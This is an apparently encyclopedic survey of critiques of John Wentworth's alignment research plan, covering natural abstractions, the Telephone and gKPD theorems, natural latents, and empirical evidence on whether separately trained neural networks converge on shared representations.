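# Outside critiques and assessments of John Wentworth's alignment plan

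## Wentworth's plan and the main verdicts on it

John Wentworth works on AI alignment, the problem of getting advanced AI systems to pursue what people want them to. At the end of 2021 he published his research strategy as *The Plan*, a long question-and-answer post on the forum LessWrong, and he has restated or updated it every year since. The strategy rests on his conjecture that the physical world favours certain ways of summarising it so strongly that very different minds, human or artificial, will end up using much the same concepts. If he is right, people could find familiar concepts inside an AI and use them to set its goals. Several researchers have examined the plan in detail, some with Wentworth's help, and they disagree about how much progress it has made and whether it can work at all.

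### From learning human values to reading an AI's concepts

The 2021 version of the plan was to clear up the confusions about agency, then build an AI that learns human values and acts on them. Agency here means whatever makes a system look as if it models its surroundings and pursues goals. One example Wentworth gave the interviewer Daniel Filan in AXRP's *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth* (2022) is the bacterium E. coli. The cell keeps swimming while the sugar concentration around it rises. When the concentration falls, it stops, tumbles and sets off in a random new direction, which is enough to bring a whole tray of bacteria to a sugar cube. Biologists describe the cell as gathering information and making decisions, but their models are equations for chemical quantities, with no variable for a goal or a belief. Wentworth knows of no good way to get from the equations to the goal,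 and the same problem arises on a larger scale with neural networks.

A year later Wentworth was no longer committed to human values as the alignment target. An AI might have a simple internal representation of human values, corrigibility (roughly, willingness to accept correction), or doing what its user means. He now held that researchers would have to look inside the AI to find out which it had.

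*The Plan − 2023 Version* gave the strategy its current form. Researchers first come to understand agency and abstraction well enough to make interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a trained network, work reliably even in untested situations. They then look through the AI's internal concepts for a good target and "retarget the search". If the AI plans by searching for actions that would bring about an outcome described somewhere inside it, the researchers find that description and replace it with the target they have chosen. This assumes that the AI holds the description in a particular place, which some critics doubt.

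Wentworth calls this script the median happy outcome among many, and he does not expect events to follow it. He chooses his daily work by asking which subproblems would block a lot of different scripts. He compares this to trying to build a solid-state amplifier in 1940. Nobody knew which design would succeed, but quick prototyping and ways of seeing the fields and charges inside a material would have helped with nearly any of them. He thinks the equivalent subproblem in alignment is abstraction, which covers what structures in the world minds turn into concepts and how those concepts appear inside the mind.

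The plan has barely changed since, though the work has. In *The Plan − 2025 Update*, Wentworth (2025) reports that he spent 2023 and 2024 mostly on natural latents, variables that make the parts of a system independent of one another and that an observer can recover from any one part. He and his collaborator David Lorell are now looking for the next piece of theory by studying what makes a given summary fit a physical system and how patterns in the data get "burned in" to trained networks. They hope to join these lines of work in one theorem showing that systems shaped by training or evolution develop internal structures that match the natural abstractions around them. With that theorem, a researcher would know which parts of a network to treat as units and what each unit stands for.

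### Why abstraction, and why theory first

Anyone who wants to edit an AI's goals must first decide what counts as one concept inside it. Researchers might pick a single neuron, a direction in the space of the network's activations, or a low-rank piece of a weight matrix, which is roughly the unit behind ROME, a technique for editing what a language model has stored. Units picked this way tend to respond to several unrelated things at once. In *The Plan − 2023 Version*, Wentworth argues that this happens because researchers chose units that were easy to measure instead of discovering the ones the network uses, whereas many people conclude that networks are simply messy. His slogan is "We Don't Get To Choose The Ontology", where an ontology is the set of things a mind divides the world into.

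He finds the same obstacle in problems that have little to do with interpretability. A theorist who wants to define an agent that copies itself soon finds that most of the work (Wentworth guesses 80%) lies in defining what makes one thing a copy of another. Someone who plants a tree wants the tree itself to be healthy, not just to believe that it is. But "tree" is a variable in that person's head, and there is no general method for mapping such variables onto structures in the world, so nobody can yet specify this wish for a machine. Wentworth also estimates that most of philosophy consists of finding precise versions of intuitive concepts. These proportions are guesses, but his argument depends only on the problem recurring.

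Another argument for natural abstractions is that people learn words from very few examples. A baby who has seen one or two apples can pick out others. In the AXRP interview, Wentworth calculated how many examples a brute-force learner would need. If an image consists of n bits, there are 2^n possible images and 2^(2^n) ways of sorting them into apples and non-apples. Each labelled example supplies one bit, so finding the right sorting would take about 2^n examples. Wentworth put n at a million for a one-megabyte image (eight million would be more exact). The baby must therefore start with strong expectations about what sorts of things are concepts. Natural abstractions would explain where those expectations come from, but human babies share a brain design as well as a world, and that design could also explain them.

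The other half of his case is that theory should come before engineering. Mechanical engineers have Newton's laws, electrical engineers have Maxwell's equations, and chemical engineers have the periodic table. These let them test parts separately, predict how the parts will behave together, and often build a new kind of bridge or circuit correctly the first time. Wentworth argues that someone in 1600 who wanted to build a mile-high tower as soon as possible should have worked on better materials and a quantitative understanding of how beams break, because putting up ever taller buildings would have been slower. *The Plan* makes the same point with gliders, since no amount of work on their range would get anyone to the moon. The 2025 update states the general rule that brute-force trial and error works badly unless theory has already narrowed the options.

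Wentworth also uses an example to show the value of good theory. Suppose engineers worry that a secure device leaks information by radio, so they redesign it until the radio signal has zero correlation with the signals inside. An eavesdropper can still extract information from more complicated statistical patterns. Mutual information measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. If the engineers instead reduce the mutual information between the radio signal and the internal signals to zero, the eavesdropper can't learn anything from the radio signal by any method. Wentworth wants equally good definitions of concepts such as "agent" or "human values".

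Such definitions need not be exact. Let u be what people really want and v the formal stand-in, and suppose the two never differ by more than ε. The option that scores best on v then falls at most 2ε short of the best possible u, because v can overrate that option by at most ε and underrate the true best by at most ε. Problems arise when v is close to u in familiar situations but far off elsewhere, because a powerful optimiser will tend to find the situations where v is far off.

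The history of engineering is more mixed than the tower example suggests. Wentworth himself points out that failed attempts to build amplifiers led to the first decent understanding of semiconductors. He argues that people should first build things that force them to understand abstraction, such as an instrument for measuring it, and tinker directly with alignment schemes later. The strongest argument for theory is the narrower one that trial and error fixes only the faults someone notices. A fault that nobody noticed in ten rounds will probably get through the eleventh. How much this favours theory depends on how many of the dangerous faults in AI are hard to notice.

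### The ideal gas and the two halves of the hypothesis

Wentworth's standard example of a natural abstraction is a box of gas, and the 2025 update sets it out in full. Even if an observer knows the position and velocity of every molecule almost perfectly, each collision multiplies the remaining error, so the error grows exponentially. If every collision made it ten times larger, an initial error of one part in 10^20 would ruin any forecast of the molecules' motion after twenty collisions, and a molecule in ordinary air collides billions of times a second.

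Chaos does not change the total energy, the number of molecules or the volume of the box. After a short time, these quantities are the only information still useful for prediction. The best possible forecast for a single molecule is then the Maxwell–Boltzmann distribution, in which the probability density of a velocity v is proportional to exp(−mv²/2kT). Here m is the molecule's mass, k is Boltzmann's constant, and the energy per molecule determines the temperature T.

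Greater intelligence does not help to predict the gas, as Nate Soares, who then led the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), explained in a passage that Wentworth quotes in the 2023 version. A being that knew the exact starting state and had enough computing power to simulate everything could give the velocity of molecule number 57. Anyone who falls well short of that, human or superintelligence, gets the same distribution with the same energy in it. So to predict the gas, they all have to use energy, particle number and volume, or something equivalent, such as temperature in place of energy.

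The energy example hardly depends on the observer's mind, so it applies to minds of every design. It is also about the easiest case possible, since physics does not conserve trees or windows, and a gas in equilibrium contains neither. The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis is the bet that everyday concepts resemble energy in that the world allows compact summaries of its parts, and most minds that learn in it converge on those summaries. In the AXRP interview, Wentworth added that these are mostly the concepts humans already use, and that they come from the small share of information about any region that reaches places far away.

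Lawrence Chan, Leon Lang and Erik Jenner, who reviewed the whole programme in 2023, thought people were conflating two claims, and gave each a name. The Universality Hypothesis says that most cognitive systems learn and use similar abstractions. The Redundant Information Hypothesis is the mathematical claim that natural abstractions are functions of information an observer could recover from many separate parts of a system. For example, one can work out how fast a gear is turning from any small patch of it, using the average velocity of the atoms there and their distance from the axle, but the jiggling of a particular atom can't be recovered from anywhere else.

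Redundancy alone does not pick out concepts. Any patch of the gear is enough to recover its speed ω and its temperature T, but also the mixture ω²T, which nobody uses. Universality therefore also requires that minds settle on a roughly discrete set of these redundant quantities.

Either the mathematical claim or the convergence claim could be true without the other, so evidence for one may not support the other. The gas example supports the mathematical claim directly, because an observer can estimate the energy from almost any sample of the molecules. It supports the convergence claim only for observers who need to predict gases. Wentworth's Telephone theorem, on what information survives a long chain of variables, also concerns the mathematical claim. Experiments on whether separately trained networks learn the same features bear on the convergence claim.

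### Who has judged the plan, and what they concluded

The assessors have ties to Wentworth. *(My understanding of) What Everyone in Technical Alignment is Doing and Why*, by Thomas Larsen and Eli Lifland (2022), surveys two dozen research efforts. Larsen wrote about 85% of it, mostly during a training programme in which Wentworth mentored him. He later worked at MIRI and co-founded the Center for AI Policy, according to the AGI Show podcast. The survey describes Wentworth's project as an attempt to "robustly point at objects in the world", with about two people working on it since August 2019. Because Wentworth was his mentor, Larsen was well placed to know what the project was attempting, but his overview is also weak as an independent check.

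Chan, Lang and Jenner worked more independently of Wentworth, though they confirmed their reading with him in person and showed him a draft. They also wrote full proofs of two results he had only sketched. Lang contributed while in a later cohort of the same training programme. Soares questioned Wentworth during a journey that flight problems extended to about 36 hours, and then at length online. Soares had independently arrived at much the same hope at MIRI, which Wentworth had criticised in 2021 for not asking quite the right questions in its theoretical work. All of them publish on the same forum as Wentworth, so this is largely an argument among people who share his aims.

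The most favorable verdict is that Wentworth is working on the right problem and deserves support. Soares, in *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge* (2022), faulted most of the proposals he discussed for avoiding the central difficulty, which he takes to be keeping an AI's goals in place when its abilities suddenly broaden. He credited Wentworth with trying to solve it but doubted that the guess about concepts was correct. One forum commenter who is usually critical of such theoretical work made an exception for Wentworth's and wanted it funded. The effort remains small, with an estimated one to ten full-time researchers according to *Natural abstractions*, an entry in an online survey of the field.

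Others accept the problem but think Wentworth has overstated his results. Chan, Lang and Jenner call abstraction an important direction, but they reject his claim that the core theory was 80% settled and find that the theorems do not support several key claims. Soares was blunter in a 2023 review, calling the technical ideas "oversold and underwhelming". Wentworth has conceded part of this criticism.

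The harshest verdict, from two readers who responded to the 2025 update, is that the plan relies on a mistaken view of concepts and values. One holds that ideas such as love and humour depend on the kind of mind that has them, so an AI may not find them natural at all. The other thinks that values are spread across a whole mind, with no single place where anyone could write in new ones. Even so, the first reader ranks Wentworth third among all philosophers of alignment, and the second thinks he is very likely in the top ten for publicly displayed understanding of the problem.

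## Whether the theorems show what was claimed for them

### What survives a long chain

Wentworth's critics mostly accept his theorems but object to how he described them. The clearest case is the Telephone theorem, named after the children's game in which players whisper a message down a line. It concerns a sequence of variables X0, X1, X2 and so on, each depending only on the one before it (a Markov chain). For example, X0 might be the state of a gear, and the later variables its surroundings at increasing distances. The theorem is about what someone who sees only Xt can still work out about X0.

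Everything that someone who sees only Xt can work out about X0 is in P(X0|Xt), the probability they should give to each possible X0. By the theorem, this distribution stabilizes as t grows. The mutual information I(X0;Xt) can't rise along the chain, because no link can add information about X0 that the previous link lacked. It can't fall below zero either, so the losses must shrink toward zero. For any ε > 0, once t is large enough, I(X0;Xt) exceeds I(X0;Xt+k) by less than ε for every k. In a Markov chain, that difference equals I(X0;Xt|Xt+k), the information Xt adds about X0 when Xt+k is already known. If Xt adds almost nothing, P(X0|Xt) and P(X0|Xt+k) must be nearly equal.

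The theorem can't guarantee that the surviving summary is small, because it holds for two invented chains that preserve very different amounts of information. The first passes along a single bit and flips it with probability 1% at each step. After 500 steps, the copy matches the original 50.002% of the time, so almost nothing has survived. The second copies a 1,000-bit string perfectly, so all 1,000 bits survive forever.

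Wentworth had cited the theorem as showing that, for most physical systems, a summary of much lower dimension than the system can hold the information relevant far away. He called this "basically proven", though he added that he had not yet dealt with the dimension of the summary. In their 2023 review, *Natural Abstractions*, Chan, Lang and Jenner agree that our universe has such summaries, but the theorem does not address the summaries' dimension. Wentworth conceded that he had been overexcited. Intuitions from physics had led him to assume that "deterministic constraints", quantities exactly equal in two parts of a system, would be few. He now thinks this assumption is arguably false in general.

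The word "deterministic" had a similar problem. Wentworth had summarised the theorem by saying that information is either perfectly conserved or completely lost in the long run, and that only deterministic constraints can conserve it perfectly. This mattered for his plan to compute abstractions because writing out how the patches of wood in one part of a chair depend on those in another takes space exponential in the number of patches, whereas looking for exact equalities only requires solving equations.

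The theorem only guarantees convergence, so neighbouring links need never match exactly. Suppose X0 is a normally distributed number with variance 1, and successive steps add independent noise with variances 1/4, 1/16, 1/64 and so on. The total noise variance is at most 1/3, so at least ½ log2(1 + 3) = 1 bit about X0 survives however long the chain is, although no two neighbours are ever equal. Wentworth discussed such cases in the original post but left them out of a later summary that many people were likely to read instead.

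### Redundancy, and who chooses the variables

To apply the Telephone theorem, someone also has to say what counts as far away. Wentworth's next definition avoids this by using resampling, which starts with the actual values of all the variables in a system. It picks one variable at random, replaces its value with a new one drawn from its distribution given all the others, and repeats this many times. Whatever an observer can still tell about the starting values is the redundant information. In the gear, information about one atom's jiggle is lost the first time it is redrawn, but information about the speed of rotation remains.

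Wentworth argued that any information that survives down a Telephone chain must also survive resampling, because each redraw affects at most one link and the links further along still hold the information. Chan, Lang and Jenner found this plausible but did not manage to prove it. Wentworth told them that the proof sketch for the first theorem in his post on redundancy was wrong, and that the theorem might be wrong too.

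The definition can also be too broad. If a system contains every variable exactly twice, resampling one variable at a time never destroys any information, so all of it counts as redundant. Resampling several variables at once fixes this example, but someone has to decide how many. Resampling also yields all the redundant information together, and the mathematics doesn't divide it into the separate concepts that the convergence claim needs. One reader of the review asked where the number three fits in. A rug, a sweater and a bottle of water on the floor make three objects, but nobody could recover "three" from the sweater alone.

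A deeper objection is that every version of the theory starts from a list of variables, and a different list can give a different answer. Suppose the positions of two particles, X1 and X2, are jointly normal, each with variance 1, and have a correlation of 0.9. Their mutual information is −½ log2(1 − 0.9²), or about 1.2 bits. The same particles can also be described by X1 + X2 and X1 − X2, from which anyone can recover the positions. The covariance of these new variables is the variance of X1 minus the variance of X2, which is zero. Because jointly normal variables with zero covariance are independent, the new variables have no mutual information. Physicists use both descriptions, as Chan, Lang and Jenner point out with a similar pair of particles.

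Wentworth replied that physics supplies the right list. Influences travel locally, so it makes sense to divide the world into patches of space and time. It makes no sense to use variables that mix five distant patches, and an agent's senses would not mix them that way. People can still describe the inside of each patch however they like, and doing so does not change what the patch shares with the others.

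Jenner was not convinced. It seems perfectly reasonable to him to describe many particles by their centre of mass and each one's distance from it, and that description mixes all of them. Small local changes of description, applied to overlapping neighbourhoods, can also add up to a global one. But a physicist who studies how the quantum wavefunction splits into branches commented that his field has the same problem and also settles it by appealing to spatial locality.

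I think Wentworth has the stronger argument for gears and gases. An observer can start from local patches and derive the centre of mass as a summary of them, without using it to define the patches. Locality helps less with concepts like money or a promise, whose instances have no obvious division into patches.

### Infinitely many windows

Even if the variables are settled, the early theorems describe what happens in an infinite limit, and most useful concepts belong to the stages before it. A gear's speed matters to someone a few feet away, but noise has washed it out in another galaxy, and Chan, Lang and Jenner add that it certainly won't matter at the heat death of the universe. Similarly, after ten steps the flipping bit still carries about 0.56 bits of information on the original, but the theorem describes only the limit, where it carries none. A theory of everyday concepts would have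 to explain what happens at step ten, and whether there are distinct levels of abstraction along the way or only a gradual loss of information.

Soares ran into the same difficulty while examining a theorem about resampling an infinite collection of variables. According to the theorem, once someone knows everything that resampling preserves, variables far enough along any sequence give almost no further information about a finite quantity computed from the whole collection. Soares found a counterexample in which the sequence kept repeating the same variable. Wentworth replied that the variables had to be distinct, which means the theorem needs infinitely many of them.

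Soares then constructed a case in which the mutual information in the infinite system differed from the limit of its values in growing finite systems. So even a very large finite collection need not behave like the infinite one. This mattered because Soares wanted to understand concepts such as "window", and there are only finitely many windows. Wentworth had defended his loose style as that of a physicist, but physicists' loose equations usually work in finite cases and fail at infinity, whereas his worked at infinity and could fail in finite cases.

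Wentworth accepted the objection and said that finite approximations were clearly the right goal. He later said that reaching them had proved harder than he expected when he wrote most of the posts under review. Soares thought a repaired theorem was quite possible and wanted to see one.

### A small cause without a small summary

The generalized Koopman–Pitman–Darmois theorem, or gKPD, was supposed to make abstractions easy to compute with. It applies when a few parameters Θ govern a large collection of data X, each variable interacts directly with only a few others, and a short list of numbers G(X) contains everything the data reveal about Θ, so that P(Θ|X) = P(Θ|G(X)). For a sample of heights from a normal distribution with unknown mean and variance, the sum of the heights and the sum of their squares are enough. Under these conditions, apart from a small set of exceptions, the distribution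 of the data takes the exponential family form. The parameters affect it only through an expression like exp(U(Θ)·Σg(X)), in which each small group of variables adds its own term to the sum.

Wentworth hoped to apply the theorem to natural abstractions. He reasoned that if Θ is the small amount of information that distant parts of a system share, those parts should have simple distributions once Θ is known. Soares objected that the theorem depends on G being small, which a small Θ does not guarantee.

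The Cauchy distribution, a textbook case, supports him. It is a bell-shaped curve with very heavy tails, and a single parameter can fix where its centre lies. But no summary shorter than the full sorted list of measurements preserves everything a sample reveals about that centre, so the summary grows with the data even though there is only one parameter. Soares therefore thought that assuming a small G came close to assuming the conclusion, since he wanted to know when and why the world allows short summaries. Wentworth agreed that this was a great big gap and admitted that he had kept forgetting to distinguish G from Θ.

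In his 2022 update, Wentworth mentioned a proof that would link gKPD to redundant information. The proof failed at the step meant to show that the resampled system keeps a sparse pattern of dependence. He told Chan, Lang and Jenner that he now thought the statement he had hoped to prove was 80% likely to be false. Their proof of gKPD itself holds, up to some technical conditions, but nobody has shown that it applies to natural abstractions.

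### Alice, Bob and the market

Soares's clearest counterexample concerns Wentworth's theory of agency. According to a standard argument, if nobody can drain resources from a system by offering it a cycle of trades, the system must be maximising some utility function. Wentworth pointed out that the argument also has to assume the system never passes up a sure gain. He thought markets sometimes do pass up sure gains, so he proposed them as a better model of intelligence than single agents.

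Soares reconstructs their argument in *A Stylized Dialogue on John Wentworth's Claims About Markets*. Someone offers a market two trades. In one, Alice loses a pepper and Bob gains two mushrooms. In the other, Alice gains three peppers and Bob loses two mushrooms. Alice vetoes the first and Bob vetoes the second, so the market passes up a sure gain, since the two trades together would give Alice two peppers and leave Bob with as many mushrooms as before.

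Soares replied that sensible traders would accept both offers and Alice would then give Bob a pepper, leaving each with one more than before. They can profit even without side payments. Suppose a coin toss will decide whether Alice gains $1,000,000 and Bob loses $1, or the reverse. If they agree beforehand to accept either outcome, each gains $499,999.50 on average. Wentworth's theorem covered only traders who could not make such arrangements, and capable minds have a strong incentive to make them.

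Wentworth changed his mind about capable agents but still made a weaker claim, that markets might describe bodies, bacteria and most humans better than the theory of ideal agents does, because there are no side deals between parts such as the pancreas and the thalamus. Soares readily accepted that many existing systems pass up sure gains, but did not think this mattered much for alignment.

Wentworth later developed the correction with Lorell in *Why Not Subagents?*, where they imagine sharing a pizza. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but Wentworth likes anchovy least and Lorell likes it most. If each can veto a swap, Wentworth blocks mushroom-to-anchovy and Lorell blocks anchovy-to-pepperoni, so they may get stuck with mushroom. They do better with a contract under which each gives up his veto with some probability, chosen so that they end up with anchovy as often as before. The only overall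 change is that they sometimes get pepperoni instead of mushroom, which both prefer. Repeated contracts of this kind push the pair towards behaving like a single utility maximiser. They list remaining gaps in the argument. For instance, people who disagree about which offers are coming may not find probabilities that suit them both.

### How exact to be, and when

These episodes contributed to an argument about method. Chan, Lang and Jenner wanted Wentworth to state his claims precisely after introducing the idea behind them. Writing out a proof exposes mistakes, as with the faulty theorem on redundancy. Critics can refute a precise claim with one counterexample instead of having to refute every version of a vague one. Precise statements also let readers see where the proof ends and the interpretation begins. In the redundancy post, Wentworth had said he would ignore the subtleties, "hoping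 a mathematician comes along to clean it up later". The Telephone theorem and gKPD had been public for about a year and a half before the three critics supplied full formal versions.

Wentworth answered that researchers should add formality only once they have found the right formalisation. He thought a complete proof was wasted effort if the definitions were going to change, so he had written sketches with about as much detail as he expected to survive. He also thinks academia rewards work that is easy to defend over work that finds the truth quickly. Jenner partly agreed and admitted that he had done things in his own papers purely to make them easier to defend. But the posts had given him the impression that a large part of the theory was finished, and he had not realised that Wentworth regarded the results as so provisional.

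Wentworth's defence applies to the rough proofs but not to his strong descriptions of the theorems. He could have left the Telephone theorem as a sketch and still told readers that it did not limit the size of the summary. Soares was also worried mainly about the descriptions. People who can't check the mathematics rely on a researcher to know exactly which claims it supports, and Soares asked Wentworth to be more careful.

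### What natural latents repair

Wentworth's bet on waiting for better definitions led to natural latents. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) defines them by two conditions, each allowing some error. Let X1 and X2 be two parts of the world, such as two separated chunks of a gas, and let Λ be a variable in someone's model of them.

- **Mediation:** X1 and X2 are independent given Λ, up to an error ε_med. For two parts, this means that I(X1;X2|Λ) ≤ ε_med, so someone who knows Λ learns almost nothing about one part by looking at the other.
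- **Redundancy:** either part alone is enough to work out Λ, up to an error ε_red. Formally, H(Λ|X1) ≤ ε_red and H(Λ|X2) ≤ ε_red, where H is the uncertainty that remains, in bits.

The temperature of the gas roughly meets both conditions.

The main theorem is about translating between two minds. Suppose two observers make the same predictions about X1 and X2, but each uses their own variable to explain the connection between X1 and X2. The first observer wants a guarantee that her variable is a function of the second observer's, whatever variable he uses. Wentworth and Lorell prove that she has it if and only if her variable is a natural latent.

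If her variable can be recovered from X1 alone and from X2 alone, it can also be recovered from his, because his variable must capture whatever X1 and X2 have in common, and hers is something they have in common. This condition is also necessary, because he might use X1 itself as his variable, or X2, since either one trivially accounts for the connection. When the conditions on the two variables hold only approximately, the uncertainty left about her variable once his is known is at most ε_med + 2ε_red, where ε_med is the mediation error of his variable and ε_red is the redundancy error of hers.

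That bound answers the objection from infinity because it involves no limit. In the paper's worked example, Carol flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes whether heads or tails came up more often, and then flips it another 1,000 times. She can nearly always work out the first batch's majority from the second batch, with an average uncertainty of 0.058 bits. The flips are independent given the bias, so ε_med is zero, and by the theorem the bias determines the majority to within about 0.12 bits. The guarantee weakens as the number of parts grows, so for 1,000 rolls of a die, comparing two batches of 500 works much better than treating every roll as a separate part. Nobody has yet calculated the bound for windows, but having finitely many of them is no longer an obstacle in principle.

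The new theorem has a full proof and does not need gKPD. This somewhat supports Wentworth's view of method, since more work on the link to gKPD would have gone into a result the new theory does not use.

It does not settle the complaint about size. A natural latent is the smallest variable that accounts for the connection between X1 and X2, in the sense that any other variable that does so must contain it, but it may still be enormous. If X1 and X2 are copies of the same 1,000-bit string, the whole string is a natural latent with zero error.

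The theorem also takes the division into parts as given. Wentworth and Lorell call it crucial that the two observers can agree on a division. For the pair of particles from earlier, the choice of division still determines whether an exact natural latent exists. The two positions have none, because they share information but there is no quantity that either position alone would reveal exactly. If the parts are instead the sum and difference of the positions, a constant, which carries no information, meets both conditions exactly.

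Natural latents do not always exist, so part of Soares's question about why the world allows summaries remains unanswered. According to the paper, a perfect natural latent exists exactly when some quantity has the same value in both parts and the parts are independent once an observer knows that quantity. Whether trees and windows come close to meeting this criterion is an empirical question.

The theorem also does not show that minds will use natural latents where they exist. Wentworth and Lorell suggest, as an intuition without a proof, that a system with limited capacity for passing information from one part to another will tend to use the smallest sufficient variable. If a mind's concepts leave much of the connection between the two parts unexplained, ε_med is large and the guarantee is weak. Even where the guarantee holds, it means only that a translation exists, which may be of little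 use if nobody can compute it.

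## Whether the mathematics describes real neural networks

### Information and how a network stores it

Wentworth's theorems can't rule out a translation that nobody can compute, because they are all about information, which measures what someone with unlimited computing power could work out. Chan, Lang and Jenner illustrate the problem with a one-way permutation, a function f that is easy to compute but impossible in practice to reverse. Each X has its own f(X), so f(X) completely determines X, and their mutual information is as large as it can be, H(X), even though nobody can actually recover X from f(X).

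Suppose one network stores the temperature of a gas as an ordinary number and another stores it scrambled by f. The two share an abstraction by any measure of information, but a researcher looking for temperature in the second network would find what looks like noise. Networks probably avoid codes this bad because later layers have to use what earlier layers store, but that reason depends on computation, which the theorems leave out.

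Wentworth agreed with this objection in 2023 and said he had spent the past month working mainly on representation. The 2025 update of *The Plan* still lists the question of which representations are natural as open. It also describes an approach that starts from trained networks. Researchers would train networks of several designs on data from real physical systems, look for what the networks have in common, and work back to the structure of the world. Wentworth and Lorell call this side of the work wide open.

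### The missing experiments

Wentworth regards his hypothesis as mostly an empirical claim, and he originally developed the theory to test it. In April, September and December 2021 he seemed to expect tests soon. In *The Pragmascope Idea* he described the instrument he wanted, which would probably be a Python function. It would take a trained network and its data and return the network's "summaries" in a form researchers could compare with another network's.

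Wentworth had hoped to have efficient algorithms for computing abstractions in simulated worlds by mid-2022, but he says that basically didn't happen. He and Jeffery Andrade tried the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by simple rules, and failed. A second experiment, on a network that generates images, worked quite well by his account. He had not written up either experiment when Chan, Lang and Jenner reviewed the programme.

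A forum comment outlines what appears to be the second experiment. Wentworth used image generators, which turn a short list of numbers into a picture. He computed how much each pixel changes when each number changes slightly, to find the directions in which the picture changes easily and those in which it hardly changes. When two separately trained generators produced nearly the same picture, these directions were roughly the same for both. Patches of a picture that did not touch also depended on the same few combinations of the input numbers and were otherwise nearly independent, as the hypothesis predicts. Wentworth called this rough heuristic testing and gave no figures that would let others judge the agreement.

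Chan, Lang and Jenner proposed a more direct test on MNIST, a standard collection of 784-pixel images of handwritten digits. Researchers would train a model of how likely each image X is, then search for the smallest summary Λ(X) that makes the pixels independent of one another. Λ would start as the whole image, and an optimiser would reduce its entropy while keeping I(Xi; X≠i | Λ(X)), the information that the other pixels still give about pixel i, close to zero for every pixel.

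If the theory is right, Λ should contain the digit and the style of the handwriting, because someone who knows both learns little more about the bottom of a six from seeing the top. In a companion test, researchers would redraw the pixels one at a time, as in Wentworth's resampling definition, and check whether the digit and style stay the same.

The three critics pointed out weaknesses in their own proposal. Keeping 784 separate quantities near zero may take too much computation. Λ might also store the digit in a form nobody can read, which would make it hard to tell success from failure. Even a good result would not show whether networks trained for other purposes use such summaries.

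Wentworth liked these ideas but did not make public experiments a priority. He runs experiments when they help him find the right answers, and he says he has a lot of evidence, which he can't easily show to others, for a rough version of the hypothesis. He is still unsure about some details, and he thinks those are the ones where it is hardest to tell whether an experiment measures the right thing. This may be a sensible way to do private research, but outsiders have to take his word on an empirical question.

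Little has changed since. The outputs listed in the survey entry *Natural abstractions* are mostly theory, and the main exception, the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, came from machine-learning researchers outside the programme. Robert Adragna, a fellow at the research group Dovetail, has been studying whether language models meet the assumptions of the natural abstraction hypothesis, and he raises a difficulty for any test of it. "Dog" is a natural latent in a collection of dogs, but the members of any subset also share additional information, which gives another candidate latent. A collection of thirty dogs has more than a billion subsets, so a theorist has to say in advance which candidates a network should learn.

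### Whether researchers can already read activations

Some of the disagreement about experiments comes from different views of existing interpretability research. Much of this research analyses circuits, the connected groups of neurons that carry out a computation, and tries to turn a network into something like readable code. Wentworth thinks this research misses the main problem, which is to find out what the variables in the code stand for in the world.

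Chan, Lang and Jenner reply that the two tasks go together. Researchers usually understand a network's inputs, so if they can work out how the network transforms them, they can test guesses about what an activation means. For example, if a neuron fires when wheel detectors are active at the bottom of a patch and window detectors at the top, it probably detects cars.

Wentworth answered that a neural network is already a circuit, so if knowing the inputs and the circuit were enough to understand it, there would be no interpretability problem. He thinks the approach has worked only for small, simple circuits, such as edge detectors in the early layers of image networks or the sine waves one small network uses to do clock arithmetic, and that it soon fails in later layers.

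His first point overlooks that the critics mean a circuit a person can follow, and no person can follow billions of raw weights. Jenner fully accepted the second point, though he suspected they would disagree about how to extend the method to realistic networks. His best guess was that a theory of abstraction could add a way to choose which parts of a network to study. If a part really was a natural abstraction, a researcher could identify it from a few of the inputs that activate it, which doesn't work for an arbitrary neuron.

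Interpretability has since moved beyond small circuits without such a theory. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) introduced a method that learns, without labelled examples, to describe a language model's activations in ordinary words. If such descriptions are accurate, human words must fit many of the model's concepts, which is roughly what the Universality Hypothesis predicts. Wentworth's standard is higher, since he wants to know that a description will still be right in untested situations.

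### Whether separately trained networks converge

Evidence about convergence comes almost entirely from people who were not testing Wentworth's theory. In 2023 it was mixed. Image networks often learned similar circuits, and researchers could often align the internal representations of different networks. But some features appeared in one network but not another, and Chan had worked on a study in which networks with the same design and data learned different solutions to a mathematical task. In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, that networks converge on a shared statistical model of reality as they become more capable. Their main evidence was that as language and image models improve, they represent matching captions and pictures more similarly.

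Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that part of this trend came from how researchers measured it. Wide networks score higher on some measures of similarity even when their representations are unrelated. Deep networks also score higher, because researchers usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match, and having more layers makes a high score by chance more likely.

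To correct for both effects, they repeated the whole comparison many times with the captions shuffled so as not to match the pictures. They counted only similarity above the 95th percentile of the shuffled scores. If the real score is 0.6 and that percentile is 0.5, the corrected score is (0.6 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.2.

Gröger and colleagues applied the correction to 204 pairings of a language model with an image model, using 1,024 captioned pictures. One measure, linear CKA, compares the pattern of similarities among all the items. Its correlation with the language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 after the correction. Another measure counts how many of each item's ten nearest neighbours in one model are also among its ten nearest in the other. Its correlation stayed near 0.85. The researchers concluded that models are converging on which items are close to each other, but not on how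 far apart they are.

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) showed that the agreement extends beyond close neighbours. For the same 204 pairings, the researchers built each model's shortest network of links connecting all 1,024 items and counted the links that both models shared. All 204 pairings shared more links than the shuffled comparisons, and the counts closely tracked the nearest-neighbour scores, with a rank correlation of 0.968.

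They then also required the lengths of the shared links to match. They weighted each shared link by exp(−|difference in log length|/τ), so a smaller τ is stricter. At τ = 0.1 the nearest-neighbour measure kept 39% of its score and the measure based on the whole network kept 35%, and at τ = 0.01 each kept about 6%. Even τ = 0.1 is severe, since a link whose lengths differ by 10% loses about 60% of its weight. It is more telling that the improvement with model size also flattened as the test became stricter.

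*Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) offers evidence against a strong reading of these results. It compares language models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters and reports that untrained models were more alike (a CKA score of 0.864) than trained ones (0.612). On this view, the models start out similar because they share an architecture, training drives them apart, and the remaining similarity comes from the architecture and from shared statistics in the data.

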